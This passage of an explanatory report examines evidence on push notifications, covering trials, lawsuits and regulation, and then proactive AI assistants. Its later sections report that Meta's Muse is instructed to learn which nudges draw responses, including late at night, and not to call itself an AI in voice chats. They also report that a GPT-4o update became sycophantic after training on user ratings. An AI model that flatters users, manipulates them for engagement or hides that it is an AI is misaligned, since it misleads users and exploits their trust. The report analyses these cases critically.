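| Phone unlocks | −0.60* | −0.15 | −0.30 |

The group that got notifications in three batches a day did best overall. They felt less stressed and more productive, and the app recorded an average of 37 phone unlocks, compared with 57 in the control group. They worried more about missing things, but they weren't measurably more anxious. People who got no notifications felt the least interrupted, but their attention didn't improve and their anxiety rose.

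Fitz and colleagues attribute much of the harm of ordinary notifications to their unpredictable timing. But hourly batches, which were just as predictable as three a day, improved only the feeling of being interrupted. The number of interruptions may therefore have mattered more than their predictability. Batching still delivers every notification, so an app could greatly reduce interruptions without dropping any messages.

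The paper compares three conditions with the control group on 28 outcomes and doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons. If nothing had any effect, about 4 of the 84 differences would still look significant. Instead, 19 did, which is more than chance would normally produce, though many of the outcomes overlap and a few of the 19 could easily be flukes. Another 108 people started the trial but completed too few surveys to be included. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so dropouts are less likely to have distorted the comparison. Three of the authors represented the company that built the app, though the company didn't sell it.

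The people who got no notifications also couldn't change their settings, but the students in the 2016 trial could turn alerts back on. Fitz and colleagues suggest that this loss of control may have added to their anxiety. If so, the same number of notifications might cause less anxiety when people can adjust the setting themselves.

### Why harm from silence doesn't rule out over-sending

The anxiety in the silent groups doesn't prove that people want the notifications they get. In the simple model from earlier, the user is better off with the company's 5 notifications a day than with none, but best off with 3. A trial that compared only 5 with none would not show that 3 is better. Testing several levels, as Fitz and colleagues did with interruptions, can reveal a better option in the middle.

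Silencing every app at once also removes wanted notifications along with unwanted ones. Suppose someone gets 30 messages from friends a day, each with a value of 1, and 30 promotional notifications, each with a value of −0.5. Turning off everything makes this person worse off by 15 a day, while turning off only the promotional ones makes them better off by 15. A trial that silenced everything would show harm even though half of the notifications were unwelcome.

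The researchers also asked participants how many notifications they thought they received and how many they wanted, and compared the answers with the app's records. On average, people wanted about half as many as they thought they got, and they got far more than they thought. This is direct evidence that people are sent too many notifications, but it's hard to tell how many they would prefer. Someone who gets 80, thinks they get 40 and says they want 20 might really want 20, or might want half of what they now get, which is 40.

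Participants' daily answers had shown improvements, but a few weeks after the trial they didn't report having noticed them. The researchers see this as a sign that the benefits didn't come from people's expectations. People who don't notice that batching helps them may not choose it, even on reflection, which complicates the idea of endorsement. The endorsed rate could reflect what they believe about notifications or what they would believe if they saw their own results, and choosing between these is partly a philosophical question.

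### When phone use doesn't fall

A later trial by Dekker and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the Buzz*, found less support for turning notifications off. They published their plan in advance, randomly assigned 205 people, and recorded phone use directly as well as through daily questionnaires. Disabling notifications for a week didn't measurably change how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. It had no detectable effect on productivity, distraction or the sense of using the phone too much, but fear of missing out increased.

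In a more positive result, people felt that they checked their phones less out of habit and more on purpose. The group without notifications in the batching trial likewise said they were more likely to check for a specific reason. So people may use their phones as much as before but feel more in control of when. Whether that is worth some extra worry probably varies from person to person.

Dekker and colleagues conclude that notifications may drive phone use less than people assume. Earlier research suggested a larger effect. In one data set that Pielot and Rello cite, a notification preceded 79% of phone sessions. But when someone gets dozens of notifications a day, many sessions will follow one by coincidence, and people might have picked up the phone anyway. An experiment is better evidence than a log, though a week-long experiment may be too short for old checking habits to fade.

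A daily questionnaire may also miss small costs. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which one notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds, which adds up to seven minutes a day at 60 notifications. People might not remember these scattered interruptions by the evening, but a few seconds could matter a lot to someone driving. The study found that the number of notifications and how often people checked their phones predicted this disruption better than total screen time did. That fits with a trial in which screen time stayed the same but the experience of using the phone changed.

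Results on attention are also mixed. The title of a 2022 study by Wasmuth and colleagues, cited by Dekker and colleagues, reports that limiting phone distractions reduced hyperactivity symptoms but not inattention. The 2016 student trial found reductions in both.

### Changing one app at a time

A small trial of news apps comes closer to the decision a single company makes. For the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* (2016), researchers asked 420 Americans to install the CNN, BuzzFeed News or E! News app and randomly assigned them to turn its notifications on or off. About two weeks later, 27% of those told to turn them on said they used the app at least daily, compared with 12% of those told to turn them off.

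This helps explain why notifications can matter so much to companies even though turning them all off barely changes phone use. A notification can move someone's attention from one app to another, so that the app that sent it gains use while total time on the phone stays about the same. If so, companies may be competing for visits partly at each other's expense, as the model of many apps sharing one person's attention would predict.

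In the trial, CNN's notifications also helped people learn the news, a benefit that engagement metrics can miss. Researchers asked three questions about stories that only CNN had sent as notifications. Of the people assigned to get CNN's notifications, 40% answered all three correctly, compared with 20% of everyone else. Some people in the CNN group had probably learned the news from the lock screen without opening the app. BuzzFeed's notifications didn't produce a similar gain.

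Of the people who had allowed the notifications, 64% mentioned the content when asked what they liked most. Asked what they liked least, 32% mentioned the content and 21% mentioned how many there were or when they came. Among those assigned CNN or BuzzFeed notifications, 37% of people aged 50 or over said they were very likely to keep them, compared with 17% of those under 30. A policy that sent everyone the same number would therefore probably suit older users better than younger ones.

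Notifications didn't make people more likely to uninstall the app within the two weeks. But thirty people turned notifications off during the study, and nearly a third of them blamed the number or timing of the messages. A company that tracked only uninstalls would have missed these opt-outs.

### What each kind of experiment can measure

Companies can randomize their own notifications for huge numbers of people, detect very small changes in use, and run a test for as long as they like. But they choose what to measure, and most of their published results are about use. Meta, for example, reported that engagement held steady after Instagram's cut in notifications. The published results of Facebook's yearlong test are unusual because they also cover satisfaction.

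Participants in the university trials reported their stress, attention and anxiety, which are closer to what people care about. However, the trials lasted between a day and two weeks per condition, and people may need longer to adjust. Someone who expects a quick reply from a friend may take a month to learn that the friend now answers in the evening. The fear of missing out in these trials could therefore fade, much as Facebook's early loss of visits did. The benefits could also fade if people start checking their phones on their own.

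Participants in these trials also went without their normal notifications while everyone around them carried on as usual. Three people declined even the 24-hour trial because they thought their employers expected them to be constantly available. If a whole team had taken part together, its members might have felt less pressure to reply. A company that sends fewer promotional notifications doesn't create this pressure, because nobody is waiting for a reply to a suggested video. The anxiety in the university trials is therefore weak evidence against cutting promotional notifications.

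Researchers could combine the strengths of both designs by studying well-being within a company's own long-running test. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* (Collis) describes a study that did this with advertising. Facebook keeps a holdout group that sees no ads, so the researchers could compare its members with other users after years with or without ads. A similar test could assign people to receive one of several volumes of notifications for a year and ask how they felt about the number they got.

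## Surveys, phone logs and company documents

Researchers can also count the notifications people get in ordinary life and ask people what they think of them. A count covers every app on the phone, but it can't show what would happen if an app sent fewer. Lawsuits have made public some of what companies wrote about their own notifications.

### How many notifications people get

For *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (2014), Pielot, Church and de Oliveira logged the phones of 15 people for a week and had them keep a diary. Participants got an average of 63.5 notifications a day, mostly from messaging apps and email. They usually looked at each one within minutes, even with the phone on silent, partly because they felt social pressure to respond. More notifications correlated with more negative emotions, but more messages and social network updates also correlated with feeling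 more connected to others. The notifications may not have caused the negative emotions, since a stressful day may bring both more email and a worse mood.

In the same year, Sahami Shirazi, Henze and colleagues published *Large-Scale Assessment of Mobile Notifications*, which covered almost 200 million notifications from more than 40,000 people. Users particularly valued notifications from messaging apps and those about people and events. The researchers collected the data through an app that copied phone notifications to a computer screen, so their participants were people who wanted to see their notifications on their computers too.

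Teenagers seem to get many more. *Constant Companion* (2023), a report from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tracked about 200 Americans aged 11 to 17 who had Android phones. Half of them got 237 or more notifications a day, nearly four times the 2014 average. About a quarter of notifications arrived during school hours. But the two daily counts come from small groups of different ages, and they also depend on details such as whether each message in a group chat is counted separately.

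Some teachers have made their own counts. In *Schools reckon with social stress*, an Associated Press story published by Inquirer, a biology teacher says she had her students tally every notification on a whiteboard for one class period. One girl got close to 150 from Snapchat alone, nearly two-thirds of what the typical teenager in the Common Sense study got in a whole day. Teachers who tried this elsewhere typically recorded dozens for the whole class, so she was probably an extreme case.

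A high notification count doesn't necessarily mean that a company has chosen to send too many. If a girl's friends send her 150 messages in an hour, Snapchat delivers them, but her friends decided how many to send. Sorting notifications by app doesn't solve this problem, since one social app can deliver both a friend's comment and a suggested video.

Promotional notifications may also be a small part of the total. Suppose a teenager gets 237 notifications a day and 12 of them are promotional. Halving the promotional ones might remove the six she least wanted, but it would reduce the total by only 2.5%, which a researcher counting all notifications would hardly notice.

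### Why signs of annoyance disagree

Muted apps, ignored alerts and survey complaints can each give a different estimate of the endorsed rate, even for the same person. Suppose an app sends a user 12 notifications a day: 4 messages from friends, 2 headlines and 6 suggested videos. On reflection, she wants the messages and the headlines, so her endorsed rate is 6 a day. She opens 3 of the messages and reads the fourth, along with both headlines, on the lock screen. She opens 1 of the suggested videos out of boredom and ignores the other 5.

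| Evidence | How a researcher might read it | Estimate of the endorsed rate |
|---|---|---|
| She opens 4 notifications and ignores 8 | She wants the ones she opens | 4 |
| She hasn't muted the app | She is content with what she gets | 12 |
| She tells a survey that she gets too many | She wants fewer | Somewhere below 12 |
| She judges each notification on reflection | She wants the messages and headlines | 6 |

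The estimate from ignored alerts is too low because she learned what she wanted to know from three of the notifications without opening them. It also counts the video she opened out of boredom, which wrongly raises it.

The estimate from muting is too high because she would lose her friends' messages if she muted the app. If the app doubled its suggested videos to 12, she might mute it. The estimate would then drop from 18 to 0, even though she would still want the same 6. A separate switch for suggested videos would reveal much more about what she wants.

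Her survey answer gets the direction right but doesn't give a number. She may also be thinking of her whole phone, in which case her complaint isn't evidence about this app in particular.

Muting can also make later phone logs understate how much over-sending there has been. If researchers had logged the phones of Pielot and Rello's participants a year after the one-day trial, they would probably have found fewer unwelcome notifications, because many participants had turned some off.

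### What the lawsuits made public

Companies know far more than outside researchers about which notifications they send and why. Some of this has come out through *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. More than 1,400 school districts have sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, as have many families and state attorneys general. Entrepreneur's *Meta Sued Over 'Addictive' Features by 42 State Attorneys General* describes one of the main cases, which began in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta used frequent alerts, algorithms and endless feeds to draw young people back to its apps. Meta said it had introduced many tools to support teenagers and was disappointed that the states had sued instead of working with the industry on standards.

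A New York Times review of internal documents, also published in The Indian Express as *‘Teachers are going to hate it’*, gives the most detailed account of notifications. In 2023 Snapchat introduced a feature that sent high school students alerts during the day, urging them to share what was in their backpack or what their class was doing. A Snap employee argued that students should be able to opt out, to "avoid legal risks around dark patterns" (designs that manipulate people), but Snap didn't take the suggestion.

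These alerts are a clear example of a company creating a reason to interrupt people. No friend had written to the student, and the alert arrived when she was supposed to be in class. The exchange shows that at least one employee saw a problem at the time, but it doesn't show how many alerts each student got or how many students responded to them or minded them.

TikTok's safety teams pushed for years to disable notifications during school hours, but the company's leaders decided against it. This is better evidence of what a company knew than one Snap employee's objection, because whole teams had raised the issue and leaders made a decision. The Times report doesn't give the leaders' reasons. In 2024, Dawn described other internal TikTok documents indicating that the company had limited its protections for young users to avoid a drop in traffic. That makes a commercial motive plausible here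 too, but those documents weren't about notifications.

An older Meta document discusses "School Blasts", mass notifications sent during the school day, as a way to gain more high school users. The document is an undated, heavily redacted exhibit listed by Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies. It shows that someone at the company considered the idea, but it is weak evidence that Facebook sent such notifications widely.

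Other documents show that companies treated the school day as an opportunity for growth. A Snapchat strategy document called classroom phone use "under the desk" time. In a 2015 memo, YouTube employees noted that people watched 80 million more hours on Saturdays than on Thursdays and wrote that more use in schools could narrow the gap. An internal Meta document from 2018 described winning schools as the way to win with teenagers. A team working toward such a goal would have a reason to send notifications during class, whatever students thought of them on reflection.

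Documents can also show when a company gives different reasons in public and in private. WUWM's *Project Gryffindor* (2026), an NPR investigation, describes Instagram's partnership program for schools, which almost 17,000 schools had joined by September 2026. Meta says the program makes Instagram safer for students, for example by letting educators report bullying. But in a 2024 presentation, the company described it as a way to get more "acquisition", "friending" and "invites". The program could serve both purposes, and it isn't mainly about notifications. Still, the difference between the two accounts is a reason to be cautious about company posts that explain a notification system only in terms of what users want.

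### How the companies reply

The companies say these documents give a misleading picture. A Snap spokesperson told the Times that the company doesn't target schools and that many of the documents showed it listening to feedback. A Meta spokesperson said that some of the documents represented the ideas of individuals, not the company, and that Meta's work in schools had largely focused on promoting kindness and getting feedback on new products. Google called its documents outdated and pointed out that since 2022 teachers have been able to remove ads and recommendations from videos they assign.

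Some of this is fair. Employees at a large company propose many things that never happen, and lawyers for the schools naturally look for the most damaging ones. Even many emails about reducing notifications would probably get much less attention than one about "School Blasts". The reply is less convincing for Snapchat's alerts and TikTok's decision on school hours, because those were company actions or leaders' decisions, not just employees' proposals.

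The companies also argue that the pandemic and other factors harmed teenagers' mental health, and that parents, schools and phone makers are responsible for children's phone habits. They say parental controls and restrictions on teenagers' accounts have made their apps safer. *Measuring Risk* (2026), published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares what Meta and TikTok told European regulators about such protections, including screen-time controls and reminders to take a break, with internal documents from the US cases. It reports significant gaps between how the companies described the protections and how well they worked. A setting that turns notifications off does little to correct excessive sending if few people use it.

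Internal documents can show what people at a company knew, what they intended and which numbers they were trying to raise, and this evidence is hard to get any other way. But even a frank email about notifications can't show the average effect of a notification policy, because it has no comparison group, unlike Twitter's experiment. Nor can it show how many excess notifications the typical user got.

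Much of the record also concerns minors, whose interests can differ from adults' in ways that matter for the endorsed rate. A student may be happy to get an alert asking what is in her backpack, while her teacher has to win back the class's attention. The endorsed rate leaves out the teacher and the other students. The student's own view may also change as she gets older. Leia Immanuel, whom Meta recruited as a teenager to promote Instagram at school, now thinks her habit of posting online is unhealthy and told the Times, "I didn't understand that at 14."

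### Verdicts and settlements

Few of these cases have reached a verdict. In March 2026, according to The Next Web, a California jury found YouTube and Instagram negligent for targeting children with addictive features and awarded one plaintiff $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. Newsday reports that New Mexico won a separate case against Meta, and EPIC, a privacy group, mentions a further judgment against the company in that state in August.

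The California verdict covers a group of features, so we can't tell from it how much the jury blamed notifications. Negligence is also different from sending too many notifications. A company can be careless about a few vulnerable users while sending most people roughly what they want, or it can mildly annoy everyone without being negligent.

The first school district's case never reached a jury. Breathitt County Schools in Kentucky had sought $3 million in damages and about $60 million for a long-term education and mental health plan, but settled with all four companies for $27 million. Meta settled last, a few weeks before the trial was due to start. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the case had ended amicably. The next district in line, Tucson in Arizona, is seeking more than $1 billion. With so much at stake in later cases, a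 company might settle the first one even if it expected to win, so the payment is poor evidence about what its notifications did.

The states' case against Meta ended in a much larger settlement in August 2026. Meta denies the allegations but will pay up to $17 billion over 10 years and change how its apps work for minors, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million and agreed to time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

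### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission has preliminarily found that the addictive designs of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook breach the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, lists push notifications among TikTok's addictive features, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, lists the same four features.

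Neither announcement estimates how much notifications contribute. The Commission explains the harm in terms of scrolling, saying that a constant supply of new content puts people into "autopilot mode". Its examples of what the companies should change include turning off infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and changing the recommendations, but not sending fewer notifications. A senior EU official later told AFP that the February findings had focused on features like notifications (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed*, 2026). If so, the published examples give little idea of what the Commission wants TikTok to do about them.

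The Commission also criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Companies usually count frequent opens as a success. If a notification policy gets someone to open an app 12 times a day instead of 8, the company's engagement metrics improve, but the Commission might see a symptom of compulsion. Someone who opens the app 12 times to answer friends may endorse every visit, so we can't safely interpret the log either way without knowing what the person thinks of those visits.

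In November the Commission issued another preliminary finding, on TikTok's main feed. Its suggestions there deal more directly with what a system should optimize for, and include relying more on preferences that users state explicitly and no longer using viewing time to choose what to recommend. In July it had also called for Meta's recommendations to become less "engagement-oriented". Applied to notifications, the same idea would mean giving a user's request for fewer notifications more weight than her habit of opening them.

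TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Meta mentioned a tool that can cap daily screen time at 15 minutes and promised to keep working with the Commission (Country News, 2026, *EU demands Meta dismantle addictive design features*). Both companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

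### Limits on night and school-hour notifications

Two US states have passed laws on when apps can notify minors, and Meta's settlement sets similar limits for its own apps.

| Measure | At night | During school | What apps can still send |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Midnight to 6 a.m. | No limit | Notifications unrelated to an "addictive feed", or any with a parent's consent |
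| California, Senate Bill 976 (2024) | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, September to May | Any with a parent's consent |
| Meta's settlement with the states (2026) | Off by default | 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., off by default | Direct messages, and alerts about security or safety |

These laws define an "addictive feed" roughly as one that recommends posts based on data about the user. New York's limit takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and her office proposed rules in September 2025. On 31 December 2024, the day before California's limits on notifications were due to start, a federal judge blocked them in a case brought by the technology industry group NetChoice. The legal position in either state may have changed since then.

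According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a federal judge entered the settlement as a court order on 26 August 2026, and Meta has six months to make the product changes. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that teenagers need a parent's permission to turn off the new daily time limit, but it mentions no such condition for unmuting notifications.

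Limiting the hours when an app can send notifications doesn't necessarily reduce how many it sends. An app that sends a student 10 promotional notifications a day, 3 of them during class, could hold those 3 until after school and still send 10. The student might still be better off. People in Fitz and colleagues' trial were better off when they got their notifications in three batches a day, although those batches covered every app.

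The exception for direct messages fits the evidence that people value messages most, but it also means many phones will keep buzzing in class. If a student gets 60 notifications during school hours and 50 are messages from friends, muting the other 10 still leaves 50.

Meta argues that these protections will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". About 30% of the settlement money depends on the two rivals adopting similar limits and making their own payments. Meta has an interest in seeing its competitors restricted, but its argument also matches the earlier model, in which an app that cuts back alone loses engagement to the others.

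The changes could provide useful evidence about notifications, since they will affect millions of teenagers and the settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information. But muted notifications, the two-hour limit, the overnight block and hidden like counts are all due within the same six months. If teenagers then use Instagram less or feel better, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from muting notifications. Meta could find out by muting them a month early for a randomly chosen group.

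## AI assistants that start the conversation

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse two weeks after a judge approved the company's settlement with the states. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than typical chatbots. OpenAI introduced proactive assistants called *dots* the same month. Both companies have explained at length what their assistants can do, but their announcements contain much less about how an assistant decides that something is worth a message. The announcements also don't specify a reward the way LinkedIn's and Twitter's engineers did.

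### What prompts the first message

Meta's earlier attempt, *Project Omni*, used a simple rule to decide when a chatbot could write first. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the project trained the chatbots that people build with Meta's AI Studio to follow up on past conversations. A chatbot could do so only if the user had started a conversation and sent at least five messages in the past 14 days, and it had to stop if the user didn't answer. According to the project's guidelines, the purpose was to provide value for users and improve re-engagement and retention. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature.

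A limit of one unanswered message is strict compared with the daily caps that social apps use. But it doesn't limit the total number of messages, since the chatbot may message a user again after they reply. If the limit applies to each chatbot separately, someone who has talked to five of them could get five follow-ups. The rule also selects recently active users, as Instagram's click model did, so some of them would probably have come back anyway.

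*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes OpenAI's first proactive product, which researches topics for the user overnight and presents the results on a daily schedule as a set of cards. It launched in September 2025 for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Pulse chose topics using past chats and the user's feedback, along with Gmail and Google Calendar if the user connected them. OpenAI said it wanted to give people focused updates rather than keep them scrolling.

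A daily briefing resembles one of the notification batches in Fitz and colleagues' trial. It can include things the user doesn't want, but it can't interrupt them repeatedly during the day. By choosing this format, OpenAI limited interruptions regardless of what the system learned about which cards people opened.

Muse and dots have no such timetable. Muse keeps working on a task after the user closes the app, and gets in touch when something changes or it needs approval. It can also make suggestions based on a detail the user mentioned only once. Meta says that if the user connects an email account, Muse can review incoming messages and point out anything important.

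OpenAI describes dots in similar terms. A dot monitors the apps the user has connected and flags changes before the user asks, such as a higher internet bill or a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago. It can also keep looking for apartments or sales leads in the background. On 2 December, OpenAI brought dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and made them more widely available in Europe.

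| Assistant | Trigger | What it learns from | User's controls | Price | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Omni chatbots | Five messages from the user within 14 days | Earlier conversations | Not replying stops the follow-ups | Free | Value for users, re-engagement and retention |
| ChatGPT Pulse | Once a day | Chats, feedback, and email and calendar if connected | Asking for topics, rating cards, turning it off | $200 a month at launch, as part of Pro | Focused updates |
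| Muse | A change in a task, a need for approval, or something Muse remembers | Conversations, Meta's social apps and other connected apps | App permissions, approval settings, editable memory | Free for most needs, with paid plans | Helping people with tasks and goals |
| Dots | A change in a connected app or an ongoing task | Connected apps and information the user shares | Approvals, a list of current tasks, a privacy center | Part of paid ChatGPT plans | Handling tasks so people can focus on what matters to them |

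Only Project Omni's stated purpose includes a commercial metric, but that wording comes from internal guidelines, while the others come from announcements to customers. Companies rarely tell customers that a feature exists to bring them back, so the difference doesn't show that Meta cared more about retention with Omni than OpenAI does with dots.

### Choosing how many messages to get

Muse's settings mostly control what it can see and do. Users can let it read their email without letting it send any, disconnect an app, correct what it remembers, or delete everything and start again. Meta also tells users they can choose how often Muse "checks in". This probably refers to requests for permission, not to suggestions, because it comes at the end of a passage about approving actions.

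Someone might want Muse to ask before every purchase but suggest a dinner menu no more than once a month. A single setting for both would force them to accept either too many suggestions or purchases they hadn't approved. They could presumably tell Muse to make fewer suggestions, but Meta hasn't published figures on how reliably it follows such requests.

Dots offer a more useful control in one respect, because users can see what a dot is monitoring and delete any task they no longer want. Someone could stop hearing about apartments but still hear about rising bills, much like turning off an app's suggested videos while keeping messages from friends. This works best for tasks the user knows about, and it's harder to use the list to stop a dot from raising things it has decided are important on its own.

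Default settings also affect how much people hear from an assistant. OpenAI turns dots on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan. Meta automatically connects Muse to a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if the user has linked them. Each extra source gives an assistant more to bring up, even if the developer doesn't change how readily it speaks.

*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee's surprise when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague found that on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read notifications from other apps. One message can therefore cause two interruptions, first from Signal and then from Muse. A forgetful person may be grateful for the second, but someone who had decided to reply that evening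 probably wouldn't be.

Other employees reported messages about childcare requests they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were *hallucinations*, or information the model had made up. Muse had more than 10 million downloads, but Reuters reviewed only a little over two dozen internal posts, many from a group where employees report problems, so the sample is too selective to estimate how common unwanted messages are. The posts do show that an assistant can send unwanted messages because of errors or broad permissions, even without a target that rewards it for getting attention.

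### How the makers earn money

Meta doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but Fortune reported that it planned to use conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI, to choose people's ads and recommendations from 16 December 2025 (Roytburg, 2025). Keeping Muse conversations separate removes the most direct way for longer conversations to bring in more advertising money. Meta still has reason to want people to use Muse often, because heavy users are more likely to need a paid plan and, according to Reuters, the assistant is central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI.

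OpenAI includes dots in paid plans, so an extra message doesn't directly bring in more money, and it costs something to produce. But if a dot starts a task in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or in ChatGPT Work, that task counts toward the user's allowance. Suppose a plan covers 100 such tasks a month and a user requests 80. If the dot starts another 10 on its own, OpenAI's revenue doesn't change. If it starts 30, the user runs out and may consider a more expensive plan.

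Large companies can try dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, after which OpenAI will bill them. A dot that visibly does a lot during the trial may help persuade an employer to pay, even if some employees would prefer to hear from it less. OpenAI hasn't said that it tunes dots with either outcome in mind. A company could also judge dots by how many hours they save, which would favor a dot that finishes its work and reports once.

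Shopping creates another possible conflict. Dots can order from companies such as Walmart and Instacart and, with the user's approval, pay through ChatGPT Wallet. A dot that suggests a purchase might be worth more to OpenAI than one that suggests canceling a subscription, but only if OpenAI earns something from the sale, and its announcement doesn't mention a commission. Some of OpenAI's examples save people money, such as getting a refund after a price drop.

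### What Muse's instructions say about nudges

TIME and WIRED have reported on Muse's internal instructions. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which summarizes WIRED's findings, the instructions describe an hourly process that can create a page for every person in the user's life. Each page has sections for facts, shared history, what the two people have in common, and unresolved matters. The instructions direct Muse to rely on evidence and to leave a gap rather than invent a detail.

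TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse analyzes the day's conversations each night. It tries to infer the user's goals, including those they "have not said out loud", and to identify which kinds of prompts work best at getting a response. One of Muse's prompts gives a hypothetical example of a note it might write: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

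The instructions also describe how Muse can learn from many users at once. Each person's Muse runs on its own *virtual machine* (VM), a separate computer in Meta's cloud. According to the instructions, "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons." The agents are instructed to remove names and other identifying details before sharing. TIME gives the timing of the most persuasive nudges as an example of what an agent might share.

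Sharing could have a larger effect than notes about individual users, because a lesson from thousands of users could change how Muse treats someone who installed it yesterday. If people generally answer more often late at night, new users might start getting late messages before Muse knows anything about when they go to bed. Removing names protects people's privacy, but it doesn't make the messages more welcome.

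A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute TIME's findings. The spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to people so it can be a helpful assistant, and that users decide how much access it gets. The spokesperson added that Meta uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product overall, and that individual machines don't pass them directly to each other. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) includes another reply, given to WIRED, in which Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts argues that any useful agent needs context about the user and the people around them, for example to recognize that an invoice came from the plumber they hired.

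That is a reasonable defense of giving an assistant a memory, but it doesn't explain what Muse counts as a successful nudge. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told WIRED that people give AI systems far more information about themselves than they get back. Nudges are a good example, because a user may not know that they are easier to persuade at 10 p.m. Muse's users can at least view and edit its memory, whereas Instagram's users can't open a ranking model and delete what it has learned about their evening habits.

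Muse also has instructions to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by noticing inside jokes and shared context. The instructions include the lines "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone." In voice conversations, Muse must not call itself an AI. People in the 2014 diary study answered notifications quickly partly because they felt social pressure from the sender. An assistant that seems like a friend could create some of the same pressure, so a quick reply to Muse may be even weaker evidence that the message was welcome. Neither TIME nor WIRED tested whether users feel this pressure.

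### Whether Meta trains Muse on engagement

These reports don't show that Meta trains Muse to maximize engagement. Developers use an instruction file to direct a model they have already trained. The file doesn't reveal the reward Meta used in training or the metric its staff use to choose between versions of Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way", but "sharper" could mean that people answer it more often or that it wastes less of their time.

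"Responds better" is ambiguous in the same way. A good human assistant also learns when to approach a busy boss, and the boss would probably approve of that. The note about 10 p.m. might describe a parent who has no time for suggestions until the children are asleep, or someone who can't put the phone down at night.

The best time for an assistant to write can depend on how it defines a successful message. Suppose that over a month, Muse sends a user 10 nudges at noon and 10 after 10 p.m., and she answers 3 of the noon nudges and 7 of the late ones. Asked the next morning, she says she was glad of all 3 she answered at noon but only 2 of the late ones, because she answered the other 5 out of boredom and then stayed up too long. Muse should write to her late if it counts answers, but at noon if it counts messages she was glad to get.

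So we would need to know how Muse, or Meta, tells these two cases apart. If Meta compares versions of Muse by daily users or number of replies, that would suggest it is repeating what it did with Instagram's notification models, which it optimized for measures such as clicks and time spent. A rule that Muse should write less often to people who regret answering would suggest that it is not. The published findings about Muse's instructions include no evidence of either the comparison or the rule.

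TIME's findings are still more worrying than a vague promise to be proactive. Meta has built a process for recording which nudges get a response, and a way to share what many agents learn. It could use both to find messages that people endorse. But responses are much easier to count than endorsement, so a company that doesn't deliberately measure endorsement is likely to use responses instead.

### When ChatGPT learned from approval

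OpenAI found that ratings can also mislead, even though a rating seems closer to endorsement than a reply does. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

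A small shift in weights can produce this result. In the invented example below, an honest reply scores higher on the main reward, but a flattering one gets better ratings.

| | Main reward | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favors honesty when the ratings have a weight of 20%, but flattery when their weight is 40%, even though the main reward still counts for more.

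OpenAI's model did well in offline evaluations, and people who tried it in a randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. In an earlier post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short notification tests can also miss how people's responses change over time.

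The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in the randomized test were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. If so, approval and retention were both higher for a model that OpenAI soon decided it shouldn't have released. The investigation also describes an October 2025 internal memo that set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI has managed ChatGPT partly by an engagement metric, but it isn't evidence of how the company tunes dots, which it released almost a year later.

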